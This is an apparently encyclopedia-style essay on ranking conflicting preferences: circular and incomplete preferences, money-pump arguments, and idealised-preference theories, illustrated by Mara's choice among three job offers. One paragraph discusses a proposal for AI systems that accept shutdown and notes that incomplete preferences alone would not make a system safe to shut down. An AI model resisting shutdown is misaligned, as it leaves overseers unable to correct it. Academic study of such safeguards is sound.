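# How an agent with conflicting preferences should rank them: idealised preferences and the alternatives

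## What does it mean for one person's preferences to conflict?

Idealised preferences are the preferences a person would have if their thinking were improved in some way, such as by learning every relevant fact or reflecting at length without error. Some philosophers hold that these, rather than people's actual preferences, determine what is good for a person or what a person has reason to do. People want things they cannot have together, and their preferences do not always determine which to give up. Philosophers who favour idealisation say the person should rank the options as their improved self would. Others look to the person's preferences about their own preferences, weigh the conflicting preferences against each other, count them like votes, or treat them as parties to a bargain. Some deny that a person needs a full ranking to choose well.

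### Wants, preferences and rankings

A want is a desire for one thing, and other wants may outweigh it. Someone who wants to sleep, for example, may also want to finish a novel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a person's own evaluation of one thing relative to another. Favouring one flat over another for its price alone is a partial preference, while favouring it all things considered is a total preference. "Preference" without a qualifier means the total kind.

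A ranking orders options from better to worse. It may contain ties, where the person is indifferent, and gaps, where the person neither favours one option nor regards the two as equal. Preferences are complete if they leave no gaps. They are transitive if the person favours X over Z whenever they favour X over Y and Y over Z. Decision theorists often require a stronger condition, which is easier to violate: if the person regards X as at least as good as Y, and Y as at least as good as Z, they must regard X as at least as good as Z. For example, a thousand cups of coffee might each contain one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between every cup and the next, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

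Reflection can fill some gaps in a person's preferences but not others. Sometimes the person has a complete ranking but has not thought enough to find it, which is the easiest case for idealisation. Sometimes reflection could fill the gap in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. And sometimes no amount of thought helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

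Before Irving Fisher and Vilfredo Pareto criticised the view in 1892 and 1909, economists largely agreed that people choose in pursuit of pleasure, and that one option is preferable to another if it yields more pleasure. On this view, a conflict between wants only means that the person has not yet worked out which option yields the most pleasure. Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately enough to do this, and economists came to treat preference itself as the basic notion. Without pleasure as a common unit, it is no longer obvious how a person gets from several partial preferences to a total one.

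It also matters whether a person wants something for itself or as a means to something else. Someone's preference between wood and bricks, for example, may depend on whether they intend to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. New information can remove a conflict between means by revealing another way to reach the same end, but a conflict between things wanted for themselves can persist however much the person learns about how to get them.

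### Mara's three offers

Suppose Mara has to choose between a laboratory job near her ailing parent (A), field research overseas (B) and a well-paid job in the city (C). She cares about her family, her vocation and financial security, each for its own sake. She can easily rank the offers by any one of these concerns.

| Concern | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | A (local laboratory) | C (city job) | B (overseas research) |
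| Vocation | B (overseas research) | A (local laboratory) | C (city job) |
| Security | C (city job) | B (overseas research) | A (local laboratory) |

Each row is complete and transitive. A natural way to combine them is to compare the offers two at a time and prefer the one that ranks higher on most of Mara's concerns. A ranks above C on family and vocation, and C ranks above B on family and security. A transitive ranking would therefore put A first and B last, but B ranks above A on vocation and security. Whichever job Mara picks, another ranks higher on most of her concerns.

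This is Condorcet's paradox, known from elections since the eighteenth century, with three concerns in place of three voters. If she stops after two comparisons, where she ends up depends on which comparison she makes first. If she compares A with C and then the winner with B, she ends up overseas. If she starts with C and B, she ends up in the local laboratory, and if she starts with B and A, she ends up in the city.

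The circle is due as much to majority rule as to Mara's preferences, because the rule gives her three concerns equal weight and ignores how far apart the offers are on each. If her parent's illness mattered to her far more than money or vocation, she could put A first without any circle. We can't tell from her three rankings whether it does.

### Kinds of conflict

Mara's basic problem is that she cannot achieve all her ends. This is not irrational, since her preferences conflict only because of her circumstances and would be compatible if the expedition were nearby and paid a city salary. Formally, partial preferences conflict when one favours X over Y and another favours Y over X, which happens in most significant decisions.

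Circular preferences are different because the problem lies in the total preferences themselves. If Mara, all things considered, preferred A to C, C to B and B to A, then whichever offer she took, she would prefer another. She would also be vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that she would accept one by one but that would leave her worse off. Preferences can become circular when a person favours whichever option does better on most of her concerns, or when the options differ by small steps. The philosopher Warren Quinn illustrated the second case with a man who has a pain-giving device in his body. Each week he can turn it up by one barely noticeable setting in return for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Each increase seems worth accepting, yet he may eventually be in so much pain that he would gladly give up all the money to return to zero.

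A person may also want something and wish they didn't want it. Mara might be drawn to the city salary and wish she weren't. Better pay overseas would ease the conflict between salary and vocation but not this one, because she objects to being moved by money at all. Her objection is a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have or act on. Because of it, her desire for the salary should perhaps count for less than its strength suggests, or for nothing.

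Finally, preferences can differ across time or mood. On the evening after a hospital visit, Mara may see the offers entirely as a daughter and favour A. A letter from the expedition may lead her to favour B, and a rent bill C. Her ranking is complete and transitive at each moment, but it changes from one moment to the next. Someone recording her answers could easily mistake this for circularity. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate the mistake with a dissertation adviser who always picks the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught. Her ranking by distance is transitive on any given day, but she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Over a term, she therefore chooses the alumni centre over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre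 two times in three.

### Do people really prefer in circles?

The best-known early experiment is in the mathematician Kenneth May's *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954). May argued that we should expect circular preferences wherever people judge by many criteria, and that utility theory, which needs transitivity, therefore cannot describe many real preferences even approximately. According to *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988), he asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. X was very intelligent, plain and well off. Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. As in Mara's case, each candidate comes first in one respect, second in another and last in the third.

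Seventeen of the 62 students had circular preferences, and all 17 preferred X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Majority rule produces this same circle, so May took the result as evidence that these students were following the rule. The number of circles alone would be weak evidence. Two of the eight possible answer patterns are circular, so students who tossed a coin for each pair would produce circles 25% of the time, close to the 27% observed. But their circles would run in each direction about equally often, and the chance that all 17 would run the same way is about 1 in 65,000.

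Shifting attention, unlike guessing, might explain the result. Suppose a student judged each pair by whichever one of the three attributes came to mind, with all three equally likely. The student would choose X over Y two times in three, and likewise Y over Z and Z over X. May's circle would then turn up in 8 cases out of 27, or about 30%, and the reverse circle in only 1 out of 27. Those figures are close to what May found, and on this explanation no student need have held a circular preference at any moment.

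The other 45 students ranked the candidates consistently, 21 of them from most to least intelligent. Bar-Hillel and Margalit infer that these students either let one attribute override the rest or traded the attributes off. They add that people who notice that their preferences form a circle are more inclined to make such trade-offs. So most of the students, facing a problem structured like Mara's, found a way to rank the options. But the experiment was informal, the choices were hypothetical, and the results do not show whether the rankings were good.

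Later researchers have fought mainly over how to tell a circular preference from a changeable one. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky had eight students choose repeatedly between gambles, and reported circles in their majority choices; a reanalysis in 1985 found only one of his violations statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues proposed a stricter test. If a person always chooses from some transitive ranking, but the ranking may vary from one occasion to the next, then the choice frequencies must satisfy

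P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) ≤ 1.

The adviser with her three buildings just passes the test, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The three psychologists applied it to 107 sets of data pooled across participants, including May's. Twelve fell outside the permitted range, but only four of these results were statistically significant, no more than chance would produce. The psychologists put little weight on this finding because some of the experiments let people go back and change earlier answers. Pooling is another weakness, because a consistent majority can hide a minority whose preferences really are circular.

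Counting choices may never settle whether a person's preferences are circular. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) proves that, when choices vary, a large class of circular preferences produces exactly the behaviour that variable transitive preferences could produce. Conversely, Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that people who choose by a partly random procedure will look transitive most of the time, so a low count of circular choices does not establish that a person has a stable ranking.

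Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, therefore also looked at how long people take to answer. People decide slowly when they are close to indifferent, which is also when they are most likely to slip. If circles were mostly slips, they should contain slow choices. In two existing experiments with lotteries, participants' majority choices formed circles in 20.56% and 15.42% of the possible cycles. In the first experiment, 54% of those circles consisted entirely of choices quicker than the participant's own median, and in the second, 90% did. After applying a more demanding version of the test, the three economists concluded that a substantial proportion of circles are genuine. Typically, people gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, several times over, and then returned to the start by accepting a much worse chance of a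 much larger prize. Quinn's man with the dial goes wrong in a similar way.

How often circular preferences appear depends heavily on the options. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), another study of lottery choices, found a transitivity violation rate of 1.2% for a set of three lotteries where the researchers expected few violations, and rates of 5 to 6% for three harder sets. Circular preferences probably exist, but they are a minority pattern that appears mostly where options trade one attribute against another, as Mara's offers do.

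### What a ranking procedure is for

Someone looking for a procedure to rank Mara's job offers might want any of three things. Mara may want an account of what makes a ranking correct, that is, which facts about her or the jobs make it right to rank A above B. She may want a method she can use to decide before the offers lapse. Or her brother, who has to reply on her behalf while she is out of reach, may need a way to estimate what she wants.

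A procedure can serve one of these purposes and fail at another. One proposal is that Mara's correct ranking is the one she would give after thorough deliberation, calm, fully informed and free of errors in reasoning. This may be true as an account, but it is nearly useless as a method, since she cannot acquire full information about three lives she has not led. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also remarks that there seems to be no easy way to work out from a person's actual preferences what their ideally considered ones would be. Simple rules of thumb can be useful as methods even though they fail as accounts. Bar-Hillel and Margalit compare them to rounding in arithmetic: it is sensible to round when the exact calculation is more trouble than the error, but nobody thinks that rounding makes a sum correct. Picking the option that wins on most counts might serve Mara well over many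 small decisions and still give no reason to think that the job it selects is the better one.

Estimates can differ from both. Her brother might accurately predict her answer from her past choices, but that would not show that she chooses well. Nor could Mara use his forecast to decide, if it is only a guess at what she will decide. His method can also fail where hers succeeds. If he asked her about one pair of jobs after the hospital visit, another after the letter and the third after the rent bill, he might record a circular ranking, even though she knew each evening exactly which job she preferred.

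Objections need sorting in the same way. Nobody could ever gather all the relevant facts, which is a serious objection to full information as a method for deciding, but not as an account of which ranking is correct. If two equally well-informed versions of Mara would rank the jobs differently, that is a problem for the account itself, even if the method is easy to carry out.

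## Must an agent rank all of its wants?

When Mara's offers lapse, she will have to choose, and even if she replies to nobody, she will in effect have chosen to stay where she is. But she can choose without ranking the offers, and she can rank them without a general procedure for doing so. To show that she must have a ranking, we would need a further premise, such as that she would otherwise have nothing to choose by. To show that she must also have a procedure, we would need another, such as that her ranking would otherwise be arbitrary.

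### From choosing to ranking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone choosing among five objects who knows she prefers one to all the others. She does not need to rank the other four. If Mara knew she wanted the local laboratory most, she could accept it without deciding whether she would rather go overseas or to the city.

An agent may favour neither of two options without being indifferent between them. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley imagines a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If someone were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two equal piles of money would make her prefer that pile. If the dollar makes no difference, her preferences are incomplete. She can still pick one, but her choice shows neither that she favours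 it nor that she was indifferent. So the fact that people always end up choosing something is no evidence that their preferences are complete.

To infer a ranking from a choice, we would have to assume that a rational person takes an option only if she regards it as at least as good as every alternative. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams reject this assumption in their introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), using the old story of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves between two haystacks. They think the donkey was irrational because it refused to eat until it was sure that one haystack was at least as good as the other, not because it couldn't rank them. They suggest that a rational chooser need only pick an option that is not inferior to any other, so the donkey could have eaten from either haystack. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in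 *Small amendment arguments*, likewise conclude that arguments like the one about the extra dollar need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

If a person can choose rationally without a ranking, there must be some other reason to have one. The best-known argument tries to show that people whose preferences don't form a ranking can lose money through their own choices.

### Paying to stand still

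Suppose Mara's preferences really are circular, so that all things considered she prefers A to C, C to B, and B to A. She has accepted the local laboratory job, A. A recruiter offers to move her to any of the three jobs for $100 per move.

| Swap | Gives up | Gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (local laboratory) | B (overseas research) | $100 |
| 2 | B (overseas research) | C (city job) | $200 |
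| 3 | C (city job) | A (local laboratory) | $300 |

Mara ends with the job she started with, $300 poorer, and the recruiter can begin again. Yet she agreed to each swap because she preferred the new job, even after the fee, to the one she had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the basic idea to F. P. Ramsey in 1928 and a more detailed version to Donald Davidson and colleagues in 1955. It also notes that the argument assumes each swap is still worth a further fee to Mara, however much she has already paid.

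If she wouldn't pay even a cent to move from A to B, it is doubtful that she prefers B at all. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends such arguments, therefore assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another prefers it by some margin and would pay some amount, perhaps tiny, to get it.

A better reply is that Mara could see where the swaps are heading. Gustafsson agrees that she must know about them in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you is no sign of irrationality. So suppose she knows that the recruiter will make the three offers in order and stop as soon as she refuses one. She can reason backwards from the last offer. If she reached it, she would swap C for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore take her from B to A for another $200, and she prefers B, so she would refuse it. Accepting the first offer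 would then get her B for $100, which she prefers to A. The pump fails because she pays only once and ends up overseas, in a job she prefers to the one she had.

Gustafsson answers by changing the offers. The recruiter begins by offering to go away for $100, leaving Mara in A. If she refuses, he will offer to move her from A to C for nothing, and if she refuses that too, from A to B for nothing. Mara again reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take B because she prefers it to A. When he offers her C, then, she is really choosing between C and B, and she would take C. So if she doesn't pay at the start, she will end up in C, and she prefers A to C even if keeping A costs her $100. Looking ahead therefore leads her to pay $100 for a job she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

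An older money pump also worked against people with foresight, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, thought its backward reasoning assumed too much. It required the person to expect to keep choosing rationally even after an irrational choice. That assumption is unnecessary when the recruiter asks for his money at the start. Mara pays, the offers end, and she only needs to expect to choose rationally for as long as she has made no irrational choice.

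### Sticking to a plan

Mara could instead decide at the start to refuse all the offers, and then do so. Philosophers call this resolute choice. If she managed it, she would keep A without paying anything.

Gustafsson finds six accounts of how it might work and rejects them all. The difficulty arises at the last offer, when Mara holds A, could have B for free, and prefers B. If she keeps A anyway, she acts against her own preference. If adopting the plan changed her preferences so that she no longer wants B, she has escaped the pump by giving up her circular preferences, which suggests that those preferences were the problem. If the plan made her unable to accept B, she had an extra option at the start, binding herself, which the original case did not include and which might have required her to give something up. Or she might now prefer to keep A because she cares about not being exploited.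 Gustafsson replies that whatever she has already given up is a sunk cost, and she now only has to choose between two jobs.

These replies rest largely on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, according to which the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen, not on the options the person had earlier. Someone who thinks that having made a sensible plan is itself a reason to carry it out will reject the principle. Even so, resolute choice is an awkward defence of circular preferences. Mara would have to turn down a job that she prefers to her own and could have for free, because following her preferences gets her into trouble.

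Another objection to circular preferences doesn't involve a recruiter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the argument that preferences ought to be able to guide choice. Mara's preferences can't guide her when all three jobs are available, because for each job there is another she prefers. Critics answer that some preferences matter even though nobody can act on them, such as a preference between the possible outcomes of a lottery. But Mara can act on her preferences about the jobs, so this answer doesn't help her.

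Another common objection is that money pumps prove too much. Suppose a person gets an endless series of offers, each of which adds to her money, but if she accepts every one she must return it all and pay a penalty. If she simply prefers more money to less, she seems bound to accept each offer and so to lose. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require her to accept them all, because she could then foresee the penalty and would do better to refuse the first offer. He admits that she will miss a certain gain whatever she does, so he doesn't treat missing a gain as a sign of irrationality, only paying for what one could have kept for free.

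Nobody is likely to meet a recruiter like Mara's. Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant, because whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on the situations she happens to face. That is a reasonable view of rationality, but it means the argument gives no evidence that circular preferences do people much harm in practice.

The argument also rules out less than it may seem to. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump works only against circles of strict preference, and that preferences can fail to be transitive in other ways. The drinker with the thousand cups of coffee has no strict preference between neighbouring cups, so no trader can charge her for moving along the row. Gustafsson has further arguments against preferences like hers, but Thornley notes that these depend on her preferences being complete. And if Mara had no preference at all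 between any two of her jobs, she would have no circle either. So far we have a good case that she should not prefer in circles, but none that she must rank the jobs.

### A bonus lost in two swaps

The separate argument against gaps uses a version of Mara whose preferences contain no circle. She prefers neither A (the local job) nor B to the other, and adding a $500 signing bonus to A would not change this. She starts with A and the bonus. The recruiter offers her B in exchange, and since she doesn't prefer what she has to B, she may accept. He then offers her A without the bonus in exchange for B, and again she may accept. She now has A without the bonus, when she could have kept both.

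Unlike the woman with circular preferences, this Mara could have refused either swap without acting against any preference. The recruiter can't count on getting her money, and might only have traded one job for another. Gustafsson concedes that this makes it a poor scheme for exploiting anyone, but he argues that the first swap was still irrational. Knowingly making both swaps is irrational, so at least one of them must be, and it can't be the second, because by then the bonus is out of reach and Mara favours neither of the jobs that are left. On his view, whether the first swap was irrational can't depend on what she does later, so she was wrong to give up A with the bonus even if she would then have kept B. He concludes that people with gaps in their preferences should keep an option if giving it up would lead to a later choice between a worse version of it and something they don't prefer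 to it.

He then builds a pump that turns this caution against her. Suppose Mara holds A without any bonus, and that sums of one or two hundred dollars don't give her a preference between A and B. The recruiter will make four offers in order, stopping if she accepts one:

1. pay $100 and keep A;
2. pay $200 and keep A;
3. swap A for B;
4. swap A for B and pay $100.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps A for free. At the last offer she might accept or refuse, since she prefers neither A nor B less $100 to the other. So if she refuses the free move to B, she may end up with B less $100 and can't end up with anything she prefers to B. If she is cautious, she therefore takes the free move. This means that when the recruiter asks for $200, she is choosing between A less $200 and B, and again she might choose either. So if she refuses to pay $100 at the start, she may end up paying $200 and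 can't end up with anything she prefers to A less $100. If she is cautious, she therefore pays the $100.

### Remembering what one gave up

Mara pays in this last case only because she can't rely on herself to avoid the worse options later. She could if she followed a rule Thornley proposes, under which she never chooses an option that is worse, by her own preferences, than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up A with the bonus to take B, she won't accept plain A. Once she has refused to pay $100 to keep A, she won't pay $200, and once she has refused B for free, she won't take B less $100. She can therefore turn down the recruiter's first offer without fear of choosing something worse later.

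The rule resembles resolute choice, but it never requires Mara to act against her preferences. Thornley proves this, assuming that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows what offers are coming, and that she can reason backwards. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y, because Y is worse than X. It would force her to act against her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z. But then Z would also be worse than X, so turning down X could only have led to something worse. She would have foreseen this and kept X.

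The philosopher Richard Bradley had already argued, in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), that rationality does not require complete preferences, only that no circle of preferences and indifferences contains a strict preference. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, extends Bradley's work with a more general form of the rule. At each point, the person considers the plans she now finds acceptable and picks one that was not worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proves that someone who follows this rule will never take a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. The result holds both for people who keep choosing the best plan still open to them and for people who reason backwards. It also covers choices under uncertainty, but for the first group the proof requires that the probability of an event not depend on what they intend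 to do after it.

One drawback of the rule is that what Mara may do depends on her history as well as her options and preferences. A colleague with the same preferences who had held B all along could swap it for plain A, but Mara could not, because she once turned down A with a bonus. Gustafsson objects to this kind of dependence. When Mara is offered plain A, the bonus is gone whatever she does, and he can't see what would be irrational about accepting.

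He may be right, but the rule's defenders don't need to show that accepting plain A would be irrational. If Mara has adopted the rule, she will refuse plain A and lose nothing by her own standards. The disagreement is about whether the past may settle a choice that her preferences leave open. I see no strong reason why it may not. The argument against gaps is much weaker than the argument against circles, because a rule that protects Mara from the gap only has to settle choices her preferences leave open, whereas a rule that protects her from the circle has to override them.

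In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic objected that an agent following the rule picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. This mattered because Petersen was examining Thornley's proposal for AI systems that let people shut them down, which relies on the system having no preference between being shut down at different times. Petersen replied that one choice doesn't reveal a ranking. An agent offered A, A with a bonus, or B might pick B today and A with the bonus if it faced the same choice again, which it wouldn't do if it strictly preferred B. The critic was more concerned with what the agent would do once it had started on a plan, and Petersen agreed that incomplete preferences alone would not make a system safe to shut down.

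The effect on Mara is smaller. After she gives up A with the bonus for B, she will refuse plain A, just as she would if she preferred B. But she still has no preference between B and A with the bonus, and she would have broken no rule by keeping the laboratory job. Petersen also shows that when an agent meets options it had never considered, its earlier choices can close only a limited number of gaps in its ranking. Mara may have to act on a slightly fuller ranking than she began with, but she did not need to have it from the start.

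### Must one criterion decide everything?

Even if Mara had to rank the jobs, she would not necessarily need a general procedure for doing so. She could compare each pair on its merits and find that her answers happened to form a consistent ranking. She would be no more vulnerable to a money pump than someone who reached the same ranking by formula, because whether a money pump works depends on the pattern of a person's preferences, not on how she formed them.

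Sen and Williams raise the question in connection with utilitarianism, which judges every action by the total welfare it produces. They accept that people often have to decide what it is right to do, but they say it begs a large question to assume that reason requires a person to subject all those decisions to one criterion, or to justify several criteria by one overriding principle. She might instead hold several values that have no common measure, and judge case by case which matters most.

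Sen and Williams reject the view that someone with several values will contradict herself. They argue that this happens only if she tries to maximise all of them at once. She can instead rank one option above another when it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. This never produces a contradiction, though it may leave many pairs unranked. It would leave all of Mara's jobs unranked, since each beats each of the others on at least one of her three concerns. If she received a fourth offer that was worse than the overseas post for her family, her vocation and her security, she could rule it out. Sen and Williams regard the remaining gaps as neither a merit nor a fault. If there are good grounds for thinking that several things matter, an incomplete ranking is no reason to change one's mind.

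A complete ranking also would not require a single criterion. Mara could rank jobs by how well they serve her family, use her vocation only to break ties, and use her security only to break any ties that remained. This would rank every job without measuring all three concerns in the same unit. Sen and Williams see no reason why a rational ranking should order options by the amount of a single thing.

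The best argument for a procedure is that nobody can store a verdict on every possible pair of options. Gustafsson accepts this and says that a person has a preference if she is disposed to rank two options in a certain way when she compares them. He likens her to a calculator, which works out sums with a small algorithm instead of storing every answer. So complete preferences do require some kind of procedure, but it might just be Mara's settled way of judging, which she couldn't put into words and which gives weight to different things in different cases. The comparison also presupposes that she ought to have complete preferences, which the argument against gaps failed to establish.

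If Mara judges case by case, her attention may shift between comparisons, and she may end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. That gives her a reason to check her judgments against each other and revise one if they conflict, but she can do this without a master principle.

The case for explicit rules is stronger when a decision has to satisfy other people. Sen and Williams think it plausible that public decisions in a large, open society call for general rules that officials can explain, and that one person's decisions need not follow such rules. Mara's brother, who is replying on her behalf, falls somewhere in between because he may have to explain to her why he turned down the other two jobs.

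## How do the main idealisation procedures work?

Suppose Mara wants an overseas post because she thinks it is field research. Before replying to the offer on her behalf, her brother finds out that the post is mostly desk work. If he turns it down, he can tell her afterwards that she would have done the same had she known. He would be relying on a preference she doesn't have but would have if she were better informed.

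Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives similar examples. A thirsty man no longer wants to drink from a glass once he learns that it holds poison. A philosopher feels less drawn to a new career as a lifeguard when he learns that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In both cases, the information seems to have improved the man's desires. An idealisation procedure extends this correction from one missing fact to everything that might lead a person astray. Philosophers have proposed several procedures, which differ in what they add to the person's mind, what they take away, and which of the resulting attitudes count.

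### Foreseeing and fore-feeling

Thomas Hobbes claimed that whatever a man desires is what he calls good. Henry Sidgwick replies in *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874) that people often desire things they know to be bad for them on the whole, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them, or revenge when they would do better to make peace. They foresee the bad effects but do not "fore-feel" them, so the prospect does too little to weaken the desire. At other times people get exactly what they wanted and find it disappointing.

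Sidgwick's procedure starts from the person as she is now and supposes that she accurately foresees, and adequately imagines, all the consequences of every course of action open to her. Her good is whatever she would then desire and seek on the whole. She has to consider every course of action because a lack of regret is weak evidence that she chose well. Some ways of living change people's desires so that they come to prefer a lesser good. A man may live until death as a "contented pig" when he could have been something better, and he might have wanted a different life if he had compared all his possible lives beforehand.

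Sidgwick calls this a "hypothetical composition of impulsive forces". Each imagined consequence attracts or repels the person, and these pulls combine into one desire, as forces do in mechanics. If two of her ends conflict, the resulting desire follows the stronger pull. Nobody has to judge that one end matters more. Sidgwick points out that the definition contains only facts, actual or hypothetical, and no "dictate of Reason".

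He calls this definition admissible but prefers another, on which a person's good is what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason. He also thinks that rational conduct requires equal regard for every moment of one's life. The two definitions could therefore differ on what is good for someone who vividly imagines her old age and still doesn't care about it. Later philosophers have mostly built on the first definition.

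### Careful reflection and repeated exposure

John Rawls applied Sidgwick's idea to whole plans of life in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with her aims and the plans open to her, and discards plans that fail some simple principles of rational choice. For instance, one plan is better than another if it achieves all the same aims and at least one more, or if it offers a greater chance of achieving them. Her good is the plan she would choose from those that remain using what Rawls called deliberative rationality, which involves reviewing all the relevant facts and considering what it would be like to carry out each plan.

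The principles do little to settle a case like Mara's. None of her three offers achieves everything that another does, so the first stage eliminates none of them. Rawls accepted that the principles eventually give no further guidance and that a person must then simply decide which plan she prefers. Reflection can help Mara understand her options better, but if her aims conflict, she still has to choose. The procedure also selects only one plan, so she need not rank the plans she rejects.

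Other writers added conditions on the person's state of mind. The economist John Harsanyi required that the person have all the relevant information, reason with the greatest possible care, and be in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". The pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author quote him in an essay on the forum LessWrong, which collects several definitions and compares them with Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a machine should work out what people would want if they knew more.

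Richard Brandt doubted that thinking something over once would be enough. A person can know that a spider is harmless and still fear it. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt drew on the psychology of conditioning, which holds that people acquire many desires and aversions by association and can lose them if experience repeatedly fails to support the association. He therefore proposed a treatment he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, at the times when they bear on the desire. Nobody praises, rewards or pressures her, because Brandt wanted only facts and logic to change her desires. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive this treatment or if the treatment would produce it.

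Suppose Mara grew up poor and wants the city salary more than her present finances warrant. Brandt counted early deprivation among the common causes of exaggerated desires. Whenever the city job tempted her, Mara would picture her savings, the pay at the local laboratory and the few things she would buy with the difference. Her desire for the salary might shrink to a mild wish. If it didn't, Brandt's definition would count it as rational, however she came by it.

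Brandt's procedure can change what a person wants for its own sake, not only her choice of means. But it tests each desire by whether the facts would weaken it, not by whether it fits with her other desires. If Mara's concerns for her family and her vocation both survived at full strength, they would still conflict.

### From copying to advice

On a simple reading, these definitions tell a person to want whatever her improved self would want. This fails when she has a need that the improvement removes. crazy88 and the co-author describe someone who wants to see a film and should look up the session times. A fully informed version of this person already knows the times and has no desire to look them up. Similarly, Mara has an excellent reason to ring someone on the expedition and ask what the work is like. A fully informed Mara would have no use for the call, so if Mara copied her, she wouldn't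 ring and might never learn about the desk.

Robert Shope named the mistake behind such cases in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978). Someone commits the conditional fallacy by defining a statement in terms of what would happen under a certain condition, while overlooking that the condition would affect whether the statement is true. In Mara's case, the definition makes whether she has a reason to ring depend on what she would want if she knew everything, but if she knew everything she would no longer have that reason. Shope found the fallacy mainly in theories of knowledge, but also in Rawls's definition of "good". Robert Johnson later raised the same objection to theories of reasons for action, and Hyun draws on Johnson to criticise a newer theory by Kate Manne in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*.

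Copying an improved self can also be dangerous. *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert, 2016) discusses an example that Michael Smith adapted from Gary Watson. A squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat and is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walked over, she couldn't stop herself from hitting her opponent.

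Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids both problems by asking the improved self for advice. He calls the actual person A and the improved one A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no faults in reasoning about means and ends. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's condition and circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for himself. A+ wants no more information for himself, since he knows there is none to get, but he may well want A to seek some. An informed Mara would therefore want the actual Mara to ring the expedition, and a rational squash player would want the furious player to leave the court and calm down. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* reports that David Sobel also favours asking for advice,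 because a person's reasons may otherwise "get lost or altered" when we idealise her.

Railton illustrates his procedure with Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would upset his stomach and make the dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus, his idealised counterpart, knows this, and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids and how quickly they would help. Given all this, Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, or at least to drink them.

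On Railton's account, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts behind Lonnie-Plus's recommendation, such as the state of his body, his tastes and the drinks available, and not because of the recommendation itself. What the informed self recommends is an indication of what is good for Lonnie, but Railton admits that the process of informing him may distort it. Giving someone so much information may alter his psychology, and he may be unable to set aside his new desires when he considers what his old self should want.

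Railton says that A+'s views about what he would want in A's place rank A's possible interests from better to worse. These views also distinguish what is good for A in some respect from what is good for him on balance, much as partial preferences differ from total ones. If A+ finds several sets of wants equally appealing, they tie for best. But Railton gives A+ no rule for weighing one end against another. A+ reasons faultlessly about means, but which ends he puts first depends on his psychology.

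### What the advisor takes as given

To be useful, an advisor must take some account of the person's actual desires. Someone who enjoys Russian novels may have a reason to read *War and Peace* over the summer, while someone who dislikes novels may have none. But the advisor shouldn't defer to every desire. Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants to drink from a glass that he believes contains gin but that actually contains petrol. A good advisor would disregard that desire.

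Tubert distinguishes motivated from unmotivated desires. A motivated desire depends on another desire through reasoning, as when someone wants to take the number 5 bus because she wants to go to the beach and believes the bus goes there. If the belief is false, her desire to take the bus gives her no reason to take it. An unmotivated desire, such as a sudden longing for the beach, doesn't depend on any other desire, so nobody can criticise it in this way. The advisor therefore treats unmotivated desires as fixed and scrutinises the motivated ones.

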